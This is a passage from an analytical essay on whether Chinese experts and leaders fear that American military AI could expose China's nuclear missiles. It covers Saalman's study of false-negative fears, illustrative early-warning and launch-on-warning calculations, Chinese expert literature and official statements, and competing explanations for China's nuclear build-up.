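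Saalman's study is also less about American AI than its title might suggest. The AI in these writings is mostly AI that China would use, and the feared American weapons she lists are fast and stealthy, with or without AI. Her study is therefore better evidence that fear of missing an attack draws China towards AI than that American AI caused the fear. American AI could still make the fear worse if it helped locate China's mobile launchers, because an attack that China failed to notice would then do more damage.

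### What counts as missing an attack

In the narrow sense, a false negative is a failure to detect an attack. For example, a radar operator dismisses a faint track over the Pacific as noise, and a few minutes later a warhead lands on a missile base.

Saalman also uses the term "false negative" more broadly. In the interview *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China's Nuclear Strategy* (Gady, 2018), she said its basic premise was that another power's latest technology or precision strike could catch China off guard. She said this is part of why China tends to follow when the United States or Russia announces a new weapon. Her example was the hypersonic glider, which China developed and tested quickly after the other two had taken it up. The American and Russian programmes were public knowledge, so no Chinese sensor had missed anything.

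The two senses call for different remedies and affect different parts of China's posture. Better radar helps detect a missile but doesn't help a country catch up in research, and owning a glider doesn't help a radar operator recognise one. Fear of missing a missile gives China a reason to improve early warning and perhaps to launch faster, while fear of falling behind gives it a reason to start new weapons programmes.

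The broad sense is harder to test, because almost any Chinese weapon that follows an American one would fit it. Saalman's later work shows the difficulty. For a chapter in Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues' *AI, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (2018), she surveyed more than 300 Chinese papers, mostly on hypersonic gliders and the use of neural networks to control them. Only one technical study was explicitly about intercepting gliders, and most of the others were about getting past missile defences. She suggested that China was turning towards offence partly because its researchers assumed that it could not anticipate an attack and retaliate. She may be right, but if papers about detecting attacks and a shortage of papers about stopping them both count as evidence of the fear, it is hard to say what would count against it.

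Carnegie Endowment research on weapons that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads uses "false positive" and "false negative" differently, to describe mistakes about whether a weapon is nuclear. In this usage, American commanders who bombed a DF-26 unit because they wrongly believed its missiles were conventional would be acting on a false negative.

### How reducing one error increases the other

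False alarms are a problem even for very good sensors, because attacks are so rare. Suppose that an attack is under way in 1 of every 10,000 warning periods, and that a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of quiet periods. These rates are invented, and no country publishes its real ones. Over ten million periods, the sensor would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of its alarms would be real.

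A second sensor can help in two ways. Operators can treat an attack as real only if both sensors report it, or they can act if either one does.

| Rule | Attacks missed | False alarms in ten million periods | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | about 10,000 | 9% |
| Both of two independent sensors | 2% | about 10 | 99% |
| Either of two independent sensors | 0.01% | about 20,000 | 5% |

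Compared with relying on one sensor, requiring both sensors to agree removes nearly all the false alarms but doubles the share of attacks missed, because a failure in either sensor blocks the warning. A government that feared false alarms would accept the additional missed attacks, but one that mainly feared missing an attack might prefer to act on a warning from either sensor, at least for minor precautions, and accept twice as many false alarms as a single sensor would produce.

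These figures depend on the sensors being independent, which is why the United States requires confirmation from two different kinds, an approach engineers call dual phenomenology. An infrared satellite detects the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, and a radar later detects the missile itself. Sunlight reflected off clouds might cause a false alarm from the satellite but not from the radar. However, operators have to wait for confirmation until the missile comes within the radar's view.

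If something can fool both sensors at once, much of the benefit disappears. Suppose 1 percent of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the other sensor. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real then falls from 99 percent to about 90 percent. If the share is 10 percent, the chance falls to about 49 percent.

Software can create this kind of dependence even when the sensors are separate. Richter and Tom describe Chinese research on data fusion, in which a program combines measurements from many sensors into a single result. Fusion is faster and can cope with noise or the loss of a sensor. But an officer who receives only the result may not know whether both the satellite and the radar detected a missile, or only one did and the program discounted the other. A flaw in the program would also affect every reading. Richter and Tom think China probably lacks a dual-confirmation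 rule, though they say they cannot be very confident.

A confirmation rule works worst against the kind of attack that Saalman's analysts feared. Cruise missiles and bombers give off far less heat than a ballistic missile, so infrared satellites are more likely to miss them. If a satellite detected 20 percent of incoming cruise missiles and a radar independently detected 90 percent, a rule that required both would catch only 18 percent. A rule that required either one would catch 92 percent.

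Weak detection also makes the absence of a warning less reassuring. In a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese leaders might put the chance of an attack in the next warning period at 1 percent. If their sensor detects 99 percent of attacks, the absence of a warning lowers that chance to about 0.01 percent. If it detects only 20 percent of the stealthy attacks they are worried about, the chance falls only to 0.8 percent. They would then have good reason to worry about false negatives even if the system had never missed an attack.

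### When launching looks better than waiting

How much a missed warning matters depends on what the country would lose by it. Suppose an alarm sounds and leaders must either launch at once or wait to see whether warheads land. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, C_fp the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake if they launch when there is no attack, and C_fn the harm from waiting when the attack is real.

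The expected cost of launching is (1 − *p*) × C_fp, and the expected cost of waiting is *p* × C_fn. Launching has the lower expected cost when

*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

C_fn is the extra loss from having waited, mainly the missiles destroyed before they could be fired and the deterrence lost with them. It excludes the damage that would happen whether or not China launched, which is most of the damage from the attack. A country whose missiles can survive an attack loses little by waiting, because it can retaliate afterwards, but one that expects to lose nearly all of them may be unable to retaliate if it waits.

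In this example, C_fp, the harm from launching on a false alarm, is 100. If most of the missiles would survive an attack, C_fn, the harm from missing a real one, might be 5, and launching looks better only when the attack is more than 95 percent certain. If few would survive, C_fn might be 50, and the threshold drops to 67 percent.

In peacetime neither country in this example would launch on an alarm from one sensor, since that alarm is only 9 percent likely to be real. Launching would look better only if a missed attack were about ten times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. In a crisis, if the chance of attack was already 1 percent before the same sensor's alarm, it is about 91 percent afterwards. The country with the vulnerable force would then launch, even though about one in eleven such alarms would be false, while the other country would wait.

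American AI could therefore make a Chinese launch on warning more likely without affecting China's warning system. If American software became better at tracking mobile launchers, fewer would survive an attack and C_fn would rise, so Chinese leaders would have reason to launch on weaker evidence. They would have the same reason if they only believed that American software had improved. At the 2018 Beijing workshop that led to her SIPRI collection, Saalman heard a Chinese expert make a similar argument. The expert feared that American advances could turn China's second strike into a "third strike", meaning that successive attacks might leave China no chance to retaliate, and said that China would then have to take countermeasures in advance.

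The costs in the formula are judgements, and only their ratio affects the threshold. If a leader thought an accidental nuclear war was ten times worse and set C_fp at 1,000, the threshold would return to 95 percent even with the vulnerable force. The formula also leaves out the possibility that launching early would not limit the damage, since the attacker would probably retaliate with weapons it had held back.

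Besides launching or waiting, leaders could send mobile launchers out of their garrisons, which would do far less harm than starting a war if the alarm were false. With C_fp at 2 and C_fn at 50, the threshold for doing so is about 4 percent, so even the 9 percent alarm would justify it. A launcher that got on the road 15 minutes before impact could be up to 15 kilometres away by then. But American satellites could detect the launchers leaving, and commanders in Washington could mistake this for preparation to attack.

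A fear of false negatives does not by itself lead to launch on warning. China could instead build better sensors, move launchers out of their bases sooner, or hide enough missiles that a missed warning would matter less. Saalman expected that countries that see themselves as weaker might accept the risks of military AI because they think being surprised would be worse.

### From engineers' papers to China's policy

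Saalman reads technical journals because they have "long offered a window" into Chinese programmes that have not yet appeared in official doctrine. Her record gives this some support. China's 2015 military strategy included the phrase "rapid response", but the 2019 defence white paper omitted it. Saalman argued at the time that technical writing showed the idea had persisted. The phrase reappeared in the November 2025 white paper on arms control, which Saalman quotes in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026). However, a 2020 textbook from the PLA's National Defence University also stressed rapid response, so readers of doctrine could have reached the same conclusion without the technical papers.

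The bigger difficulty is that Saalman's contrast sets a largely technical Chinese literature against the worries of American military analysts. Engineers who work on sensors write about detecting things because that is their job, and American radar engineers write similar papers. Radar engineers commonly fix an acceptable rate of false alarms and then try to detect as many targets as they can within it. A paper that reports better detection may therefore have already dealt with false alarms in a line about test conditions. A fair comparison would look at the same profession in both countries, either engineers or strategists.

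Some of the detection research probably has little to do with nuclear retaliation. Richter and Tom find that PLA writers usually discuss detecting cruise missiles and stealth aircraft as a step toward shooting them down. An engineer trying to spot a stealth bomber in time for the air force to intercept it is worried about missing an attack, but this work is not evidence of how readily China would launch a nuclear missile.

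The two countries were also at different stages when Saalman wrote. The United States had operated warning systems for decades and had its own false alarms to study, while the 2012 article she cited urged China to finish building such a system. People without a working warning system tend to worry about attacks they cannot detect, and may start to worry about false alarms once they have had a few. If that explains the contrast, the contrast should fade as China gains experience. The sample is already dated in this respect. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, judge that China has since put in place what it needs for a rudimentary version of launch on warning.

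Chinese specialists do write about false alarms. Richter and Tom list several technical papers, including a 2019 study of their causes in infrared warning satellites and a 2020 review of ways to suppress them, both by authors connected with the Air Force Early Warning Academy. In 2021 another team proposed reducing false alarms by comparing successive scans. That year an expert writing in the *PLA Daily* cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a reason not to automate nuclear retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA colonel, warned in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if the major powers kept their nuclear forces at higher readiness.

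Saalman told Gady that Chinese military planners also recognise that false information fed into their systems could trigger a false positive, and that this is partly why China is interested in quantum encryption. She found relatively little discussion in the journals of keeping a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve the decision, but she was encouraged to hear a Chinese speaker at a security forum in Beijing call this necessary.

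Other evidence supports her. Richter and Tom note that the 2020 textbook treats rapid response and high alert as prerequisites for the later development of China's nuclear forces and hardly mentions false alarms. They also report that the director of a Rocket Force research office won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. If the praise came from within the PLA, it is a more direct sign of official priorities than an engineering paper. But this is only one case, and the measures may have been unrelated to verifying alarms.

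Chinese specialists probably worry seriously about missed attacks, and some probably worry about them more than about false alarms. The evidence does not show how Xi Jinping or the Central Military Commission would rank the two. A leader responsible for the whole country might set C_fp, the harm from a false alarm, much higher than an engineer working to make radar more sensitive.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study. In 2019 Saalman mentioned forthcoming work on 400 newer technical writings, which continued to stress speed and accuracy of response, but she did not report how often each of the two fears appeared. Later surveys, such as *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023), quote and annotate Chinese authors without measuring which mistake they fear more. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear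 Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a SIPRI report that Saalman co-wrote, still cites the original 2018 article when explaining the two errors.

Researchers could easily repeat Saalman's work. They could draw a random sample of Chinese papers on early warning from before and after 2018, take a matching American sample, and have two people independently record which errors each paper discusses and which it treats as worse. If the Chinese papers written since 2018 gave false alarms as much attention as the American ones, that would suggest that the fear Saalman recorded belonged to a stage in building China's warning system. If they still stressed missed attacks after China had operated satellites and radars for years, the fear would look more durable.

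## What Chinese experts and officials say about American military AI

The 904 writings in Saalman's study mostly concern AI that China might use. Other Chinese authors, including officers at military academies, researchers at government institutes and university scholars, have written directly about what American AI could do to China's nuclear forces. Their work is good evidence that many Chinese specialists think American AI threatens China's deterrent (premise 2). It is much harder to tell from public sources whether Xi Jinping and the Central Military Commission think so too (premise 3).

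### Weakening a deterrent without destroying it

Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University argued in a 2018 report that AI can weaken the credibility of a retaliatory force without destroying it. Deterrence depends on what the opponent expects. Suppose China could land at least one warhead on an American city after 95 percent of first strikes, but new tracking software persuades an American president that the figure is 40 percent. China has lost no missiles, yet the president may now take risks over Taiwan that once looked too dangerous. A similar problem arises if Chinese leaders wrongly think the president believes this. They will expect the United States to push harder in a crisis, and may want to show that their missiles can still get through. A missile test that foreign sensors can watch, like the 2024 launch from Hainan, might help show this, even though it wouldn't make China's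 launchers harder to find.

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy published a more direct version of the worry in September 2019. According to *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, a June 2025 survey of Chinese writing published in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, the center's argument was that AI could improve counterforce by detecting targets, sorting data and speeding up decisions.

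In *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, Ding and Jiang (2025) accuse the United States of letting AI spread from conventional weapons into its nuclear forces in order to stay ahead. They think this makes a pre-emptive nuclear strike more likely in a crisis. In the long run, they expect it to start an arms race in AI weapons and leave each country knowing less about the other's forces. They want China to strengthen its own AI combat capabilities, promote international rules for military AI and look for common interests with the United States.

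The Jamestown Foundation survey cites a March 2025 text from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, almost certainly the same article, as predicting that American AI would lead China to make its nuclear forces more mobile and better at penetrating defences. This is the closest the experts come to describing the effect that premise 4 requires, but it is a forecast by scholars and doesn't show what the PLA has decided. Better penetration would also help only against missile defence, because it doesn't protect missiles from being destroyed on the ground.

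Chinese experts also worry that AI could help hackers find unknown flaws in the networks that control nuclear weapons, and alter malicious code so that defenders do not recognise it. Analysts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology warned in 2021 that such an attack could paralyse nuclear systems very quickly. Leaders might feel pressure to use their weapons before they knew who was responsible, especially in a country that planned to launch on warning. Other Chinese authors suggested adding spare links to information networks and making critical infrastructure harder for an enemy to map.

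A 2021 commentary in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, described drone swarms that could get through several layers of air defence and attack launchers, command posts and warning systems. The attacker would then have "unilaterally assured destruction", a play on the Cold War term "mutual assured destruction". This extends an older fear that conventional weapons could threaten an opponent's nuclear forces. In 2018 Zhang Yan, a scholar at the PLA's National Defence University, wrote that precision guidance and information networks had made this possible.

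No single American promise would address all of these separate worries. Even if the United States kept AI entirely out of its nuclear command system, it could still use AI to hack, steer drones or track mobile launchers with conventional forces.

Huang (2020) argues in *智能武器* ("Intelligent Weapons") that a state that leads in AI would be more inclined to use or threaten strategic nuclear weapons to gain an overall advantage. Huang adds that a state that expected to lose an AI-driven war might turn to smaller, tactical nuclear weapons to regain the initiative locally. Huang writes about states in general, but if China were the weaker side, using tactical nuclear weapons this way would mean abandoning its no-first-use policy.

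Some of the same literature is more hopeful. According to the Jamestown survey, Chinese scholars expect AI to sort warning data quickly and help tell false alarms from real attacks, which would give leaders more time to decide. It could also search a country's own networks for weaknesses before an enemy found them. Most of these benefits go to the country that owns the software, but better American warning software would also help China by making an American president less likely to launch at it by mistake.

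### Where the experts disagree

Jia and Wang (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The Impact of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance"), deny that AI affects the stability that rests on nuclear deterrence. Jia taught at China Foreign Affairs University and Wang at Peking University. They expect AI to make individual weapons more capable and unmanned ones cheaper. They also expect it to speed up the "Boyd cycle" of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and to let armed forces operate as decentralised networks, which are more flexible and harder to destroy. In their view, these changes strengthen the great powers' conventional deterrence and help preserve a fragile balance between them.

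This conclusion holds only if conventional and nuclear war stay fairly separate. If faster and cheaper conventional forces could also destroy nuclear launchers, Jia and Wang would be reassured by the same improvements that worried Zhang Yan and the *PLA Daily*.

Jia and Wang also describe AI as essentially a tool that processes data by explicit rules. That was a reasonable description in 2020, but it fits today's systems less well because they can work through long tasks on their own.

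The Jamestown survey found two more specific disputes. One is over whether conventionally armed drones could threaten nuclear forces. Sceptics say that such drones cannot break open a reinforced silo, have a shorter range than ballistic missiles, and would have to search mountain caves and other remote places. The silo objection is sound, but it does not apply to truck-mounted launchers, so for those the sceptics have to rely on their arguments about range and terrain.

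The other dispute is about whether underwater drones guided by AI could find and follow missile submarines. Some Chinese analysts think they could. A researcher at the University of International Relations in Beijing wrote in December 2024 that Chinese scholars were studying the problem because China's missile submarines are fewer and perform worse than those of other nuclear powers. Sceptics say no navy could deploy enough drones to cover the necessary stretch of sea.

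These disputes may involve fewer people than the survey suggests. For both sceptical positions, the survey cites only Peking University's *Journal of International Studies* for 2020. Jia and Wang published in that journal that year, so the sceptical side may consist of their article alone. The article's points about terrain and the size of the sea agree with much of what Horowitz, and Fetter and Sankaran, found independently, but one article would not show that Chinese experts are evenly divided.

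Some Chinese authors would like China to use the same technology. The Jamestown survey mentions the idea that China could build large numbers of cheap underwater drones to watch the chokepoints that submarines must pass through. One text in Su and Yuan's bibliography for the European Leadership Network, a research organisation in London, lists, as one use of AI, predicting where an enemy may deploy nuclear weapons. Authors who expect this technology to work for China have reason to expect it to work for the United States. It would probably work better for the United States, because Chinese submarines have to pass through chokepoints, while American ones can easily reach the open ocean.

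### The New York Times review

On 23 November 2026, four days after the Shenzhen summit, *The New York Times* published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies by Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent, who also spoke to experts and former American officials. The main finding, according to Stanciuc's *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (2026), is that Chinese researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. The studies came from both military and civilian institutes, according to *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* (2026) in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan.

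Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research institute, wrote that the United States could shorten its nuclear decision-making "from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less". The 90-second figure drew the most attention.

The researchers' sentence about 90 seconds refers to American decisions. Al Bayan applies the figure to anyone deciding in a nuclear crisis, and says Chinese leaders would have to choose between launching on warning and losing their whole arsenal. The time Chinese leaders have depends on how long the missile flies and how soon their sensors detect it.

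A faster American decision would help somewhat in hitting a moving launcher, but in a planned first strike a president could take a week to decide without losing anything if the plan stayed secret. The traditional 15 to 30 minutes resembles the time an American president would have to respond to incoming missiles. Speeding up that response would threaten Chinese missiles only if China had already fired or American sensors wrongly reported that it had. Neither Stanciuc nor Al Bayan explains how the two researchers arrived at their figure, which is better evidence of the researchers' worries than of what American software can do.

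Some of the people Buckley consulted went beyond premise 2. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst who studies China's nuclear strategy, said that Beijing sees AI as making it much harder for its missiles to survive. According to Al Bayan, Brown also warned that the United States might become able to strike as soon as it detected Chinese missiles moving. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at CISS, wrote to the newspaper that the risks are a serious concern in Beijing.

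Both comments bear on premise 3, but neither comes from a decision-maker. Brown is an American inferring what Chinese leaders believe. Sun is much closer to Beijing's policy debates, but is still a university researcher. A Chinese scholar who writes to an American newspaper may also hope to encourage American restraint. Sun's comment may be true, but Sun might have written it whether the leaders were very worried or only slightly worried.

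The number of studies is also a poor measure of how common the fear is, because people who think American military AI is unimportant seldom write about it. More than 100 studies are enough to show that the fear is not limited to a few authors, but not what share of PLA officers or nuclear planners hold it.

### Why the advantage looks American

Many Chinese authors worry about the United States in particular using AI to find China's missiles, because they think it is ahead in AI. The clearest evidence is a review of 59 PLA-linked Chinese journal articles by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET found that Chinese experts rate American AI above their own, and it rejects the idea that the American military is behind the PLA in adopting AI. It recommends restricting the PLA's access to data, personnel and advanced semiconductors to keep the American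 lead.

Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, told *The New York Times* that the American lead in advanced chips adds to Chinese worry. Stanciuc notes that, the week before, an American commission had reported that China's military was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips. Xi has acknowledged that China is behind in AI. In *AI Empowerment of National Security*, Zhu quotes him telling the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that China must "face the gaps squarely" (unofficial translation).

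American spending supports this impression. In the CISS report *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* ("The Challenges of Militarised AI and US-China Cooperation in Response"), Zhu Rongsheng (2021), Chen's co-author, writes that the Pentagon's investment in AI rose from about $600 million in the 2016 financial year to $927 million in 2020 and paid for over 600 projects.

A lead in chips lets a country train better software and process more satellite images, but a strike on dispersed launchers would also need the right satellites and missiles, which are the harder part of the problem. A Chinese planner therefore can't conclude from better American chips alone that the United States can find China's launchers.

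CSET found that many of the Chinese experts feared that AI in either country, not just the United States, could undermine strategic stability or cause unintended escalation. Al Bayan mentions a 2026 study by two Chinese military institutes that warned against relying on AI too hastily. The institutes were concerned that in a crisis algorithms might amplify false or misleading data and push commanders into disastrous decisions.

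Another Chinese author cited in the Jamestown survey argues that AI trained on nuclear data is likely to be unreliable because good data are scarce. Few events in the nuclear domain produce usable examples, and the data that exist are hard to obtain. The same argument applies to American software for recognising Chinese launchers, so anyone who accepts it should fear American AI somewhat less, at least as a means of finding missiles. The remaining danger would be that American commanders trusted the software anyway and ordered a strike that failed.

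### From Xi's speeches to university journals

The table lists the sources by how close their authors are to decisions about China's nuclear forces, from closest to furthest, starting with Xi. He chairs the Central Military Commission, so a statement by him that American AI endangers China's missiles would be strong evidence for premise 3.

| Source | Content on AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
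| Xi's speeches | China should build an "intelligent" military faster and close its gaps in AI | Any link between American AI and the survival of China's nuclear forces |
| White papers and position papers | Military AI is one of several developments disturbing strategic stability | Which American systems matter, and whether they could find Chinese missiles |
| A senior official of the Central Military Commission | AI will transform armed forces and gives China a chance to catch up | The danger to China's deterrent |
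| Military textbooks | Little in the published surveys | An accepted PLA view of American AI |
| Researchers at PLA academies | 90-second American decisions, drone swarms, cyberattacks | Whether commanders agree |
| University scholars | Pre-emptive strikes and arms races, or no effect on nuclear deterrence | Knowledge of secret plans |

**Leaders' speeches.** According to Su and Yuan, Xi used the October 2017 party congress to call for combining AI with the real economy and for faster development of an intelligent military. In his report to the next congress, in 2022, he called for a strong system of strategic deterrence and, in the same passage, for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces. He presented both as things for China to build and did not present American AI as the reason for a stronger deterrent.

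Xi and Trump agreed in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Al Bayan notes that the announced results of the Shenzhen summit in November did not cover AI in nuclear arsenals. If Chinese leaders were very afraid of American AI, they might have pressed to include that topic, though they may have done so privately and failed.

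The defence white papers of 2015 and 2019 discussed "intelligentised" weapons and warfare as a general trend. A 2021 position paper on military AI opposed using the technology to undermine a country's sovereignty and territorial security, which Su and Yuan read as a possible red line. The most relevant document is the arms control white paper of 27 November 2025. Jiang notes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2026) that it was the first to devote a chapter to China's proposals for governing outer space, cyberspace and AI.

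Jiang summarises a passage in which the government says that better missile defences, along with military uses of space, cyberspace and AI, are changing the balance between offence and defence and bringing new shocks to global strategic stability. This is official evidence that the government connects AI with nuclear danger, and the best public support for premise 3. But because the sentence also covers missile defence, space and cyberspace, a leader who worried almost entirely about missile defence could approve it as written.

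Jiang adds that Beijing blames the danger on the unilateralism of particular countries, not on the technologies themselves. The remark is useful, but Jiang also co-wrote the 2025 article with Ding, and so came to the white paper already convinced that American AI was destabilising.

Su and Yuan quote Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology body and was much closer to the decisions than any scholar in the surveys. Liu expected AI to bring "a profound military revolution" and urged the PLA to seize the opportunity, using a Chinese phrase for overtaking on a bend. In the quoted passage, Liu treats AI as a chance for China to catch up with stronger militaries and does not mention the survival of China's missiles.

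Military textbooks are good evidence of PLA thinking because they teach officers the ideas that the PLA accepts. The 2020 National Defence University textbook emphasises rapid response, but this could reflect fear of any fast attack, not of AI in particular. None of the Chinese texts that the Jamestown survey cites on AI is a textbook. A chapter in the next edition on the threat that American AI poses to mobile launchers would be much stronger evidence of PLA concern than many more journal articles.

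The Academy of Military Science answers to the Central Military Commission, and its staff may also write classified studies, so the 90-second estimate is more significant than the same number in a university journal. It is still the opinion of two researchers, and an institute of that size can publish differing opinions.

Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies, a foreign ministry think tank, wrote in April 2025 that AI in nuclear command systems would raise the risk of escalation. In 2018 Yang Yi, a vice-president of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, said that AI would redefine global strategic stability. Yang Yi was speaking at a Beijing security forum that had put AI and warfare on its agenda for the first time, according to *专家:人工智能造就全新作战模式 要准确把握趋势* ("Expert: AI Creates Entirely New Modes of Combat") (Yang 2018).

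**University scholars** write most openly about the nuclear danger but have the least access to nuclear plans. Huang, for instance, was a lecturer at centres for Canadian studies and the Maritime Silk Road at a university in Guangzhou, a job with no obvious link to the Rocket Force. Research funding can also discourage scholars from playing down the subject. A Shanghai government grant for research on AI in American nuclear forces, for example, helped pay for Ding and Jiang's article.

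Chinese experts and officials who are closer to nuclear decisions say less about AI and China's nuclear weapons. Leaders may share the fear but keep quiet because admitting that their missiles were becoming easier to find would weaken deterrence, or they may not think about it much. Secrecy makes it hard to tell which. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) describes both the American and Chinese governments as opaque about AI in nuclear command.

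The public record can settle little about whether Chinese leaders seriously fear American AI. As a rough calculation, suppose an analyst starts out thinking it 50 percent likely that they do. The analyst also assumes that leaders who had this fear would be 90 percent likely to keep quiet about it in public, and that leaders who didn't have it would certainly say nothing. Silence would then lower the analyst's estimate only to about 47 percent.

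Suppose that a large expert literature would be 95 percent likely if the leaders were afraid and 80 percent likely if they were not, because scholars also follow fashions and foreign debates. That literature then raises the probability that they are afraid by a similar amount, and the two pieces of evidence together leave it at about 52 percent. These numbers are invented, but anyone who draws a strong conclusion about Xi's beliefs from either the speeches or the journals has to explain why the evidence would have looked very different if the conclusion were false.

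The public Chinese texts that connect AI with nuclear stability also came too late to have influenced the decision that Zhang places in 2015–16. They begin in 2018, and Buckley's review covers recent ones. Classified studies may have come earlier.

### Borrowed fears

Chinese authors often repeat Western analyses, so it is unclear whose fear the surveys are measuring. Su and Yuan quote two PLA analysts whose account of AI in the nuclear field follows a 2019 article by James Johnson, a Western scholar, in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. Zhu's 2021 report opens with a list, taken from foreign researchers, of countries whose armed forces are investing in AI, including China. Chinese scholars writing about the PLA's spending on AI may find it easier to cite a European report than a Chinese one.

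In *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, a chapter of the SIPRI volume that Saalman edited in 2019, Cai notes that people have called AI and unmanned vehicles the "second nuclear weapon" and suggests that a new cold war driven by AI may already have begun.

Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), criticise comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons and with the Cold War. They argue that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons stress that both technologies are disruptive but neglect how differently they work, and that the Cold War comparison reduces international politics to two powers. Su and Jia are writing about scholars and policymakers generally, and are mainly concerned with how these comparisons distort plans for governing AI. But their criticism also applies to Chinese authors who describe AI in terms that American strategists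 developed for the Soviet Union.

Western institutions have also helped create some of the evidence. SIPRI commissioned Cai's chapter for a project on AI and nuclear risk. A bureau responsible for arms control funded the European Leadership Network's bibliographies, and Su and Yuan set out the Western debate first and arranged the Chinese texts against it. CISS has worked with the Brookings Institution since 2019. Chinese scholars in such projects are answering questions that foreigners chose. They might have put missile defence first if asked an open question about what threatens China's deterrent.

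Repetition also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. If twenty Chinese articles take their argument from Johnson, they show that Chinese authors find it worth repeating, but together they offer only one analysis of whether AI can find missiles. The borrowing can even be circular. A Western scholar argues that AI could endanger mobile launchers, a PLA analyst repeats the argument, and another Western scholar reports it as a Chinese fear in a survey of Chinese views. Later Western scholars can then cite that survey as evidence that the danger is real enough to alarm Beijing.

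Chinese writers may be sincere even if they learned their fears from American experts. Chinese officers cannot inspect the Pentagon's software, so they have good reason to take American experts seriously about American weapons. If respected American scholars say that the United States is becoming able to destroy hidden missiles, as Lieber and Press did in 2017, ignoring them would be reckless. For premise 2, it does not matter where the belief came from, so long as the Chinese experts hold it.

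Chinese authors also seem to do more than copy foreign articles. The Beijing researcher who wrote about submarines started from the weaknesses of China's fleet. Jia and Wang knew the international debate and rejected its usual conclusion. Ding and Jiang added recommendations for China. Authors who only copied foreign articles would have little reason to fit the argument to China's forces or to disagree with it.

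If Chinese experts learned of the danger partly from American publications, then careful American work on the limits of tracking, such as Fetter and Sankaran's, could also reach them and might reduce their fear. But it may not persuade them as easily, because Chinese planners can see why an American would want them to believe their missiles are safe, and are likely to find American warnings of danger more convincing.

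## The case that other causes explain China's nuclear build-up

The main published explanations attribute China's build-up to American missile defences and precision weapons, rivalry with the United States, Xi's political beliefs, or a wish for more leverage in a conflict over Taiwan, and do not include AI as a cause. If these causes are enough by themselves to explain the build-up, premise 4 is false for the size and basing of the force, and premise 3 may be false too.

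All of these explanations are inferences by outsiders. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025), a survey written at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, calls Xi's reasons "ultimately a mystery to Western audiences, and perhaps even to Chinese officials".

### What Chinese writers feared before AI

Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, reviewed Chinese writing on military affairs to judge whether China would give up its strategy of assured retaliation. Their review is a useful baseline because it came out about three years before the first public Chinese texts that connect AI with nuclear stability. Cunningham and Fravel thought missile defences and long-range conventional strike were the American advances most likely to undermine China's deterrent.

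Kulacki (2015) reported in *China's Nuclear Forces Feeling U.S. Pressure* that Chinese strategists feared the combination of fast conventional missiles and missile defences. The missiles might destroy most of China's small nuclear force, and the defences might then stop the few weapons left.

The strategists had good reason to worry. The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang later modelled American first strikes on China's nuclear forces of 2000 and 2010. He found that the 2000 force was highly vulnerable, and that even in 2010, after fielding mobile ICBMs, China could not count on landing a single warhead in retaliation. China therefore had a reason to build more missiles years before Chinese authors began writing about American AI.

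Cunningham and Fravel knew about these fears but predicted that China would expand its arsenal modestly and avoid a costly arms race. In a February 2016 policy brief, *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel 2016), they still called a dramatic increase unlikely. According to Zhang, China's leaders were deciding on such an increase at about that time.

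So China's fears in 2015 do not obviously explain its nuclear forces in 2026. Either those fears grew, or China gained another motive, or Cunningham and Fravel underestimated how strongly China would respond to the fears it already had. Fear of American AI could be the additional motive, but so could several others.

### Making sure of retaliation

The simplest explanation is that China still wants to be sure it can retaliate, but needs a larger force to do so because American weapons have improved. According to Cheng, Cunningham defended this view in a 2023 debate, and the Chinese nuclear expert Li Bin holds a similar one. Li Bin writes in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* that missile defence alarms Chinese security experts more than anything else. They have worried about it since the 1980s, when the Reagan administration proposed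 its Strategic Defense Initiative.

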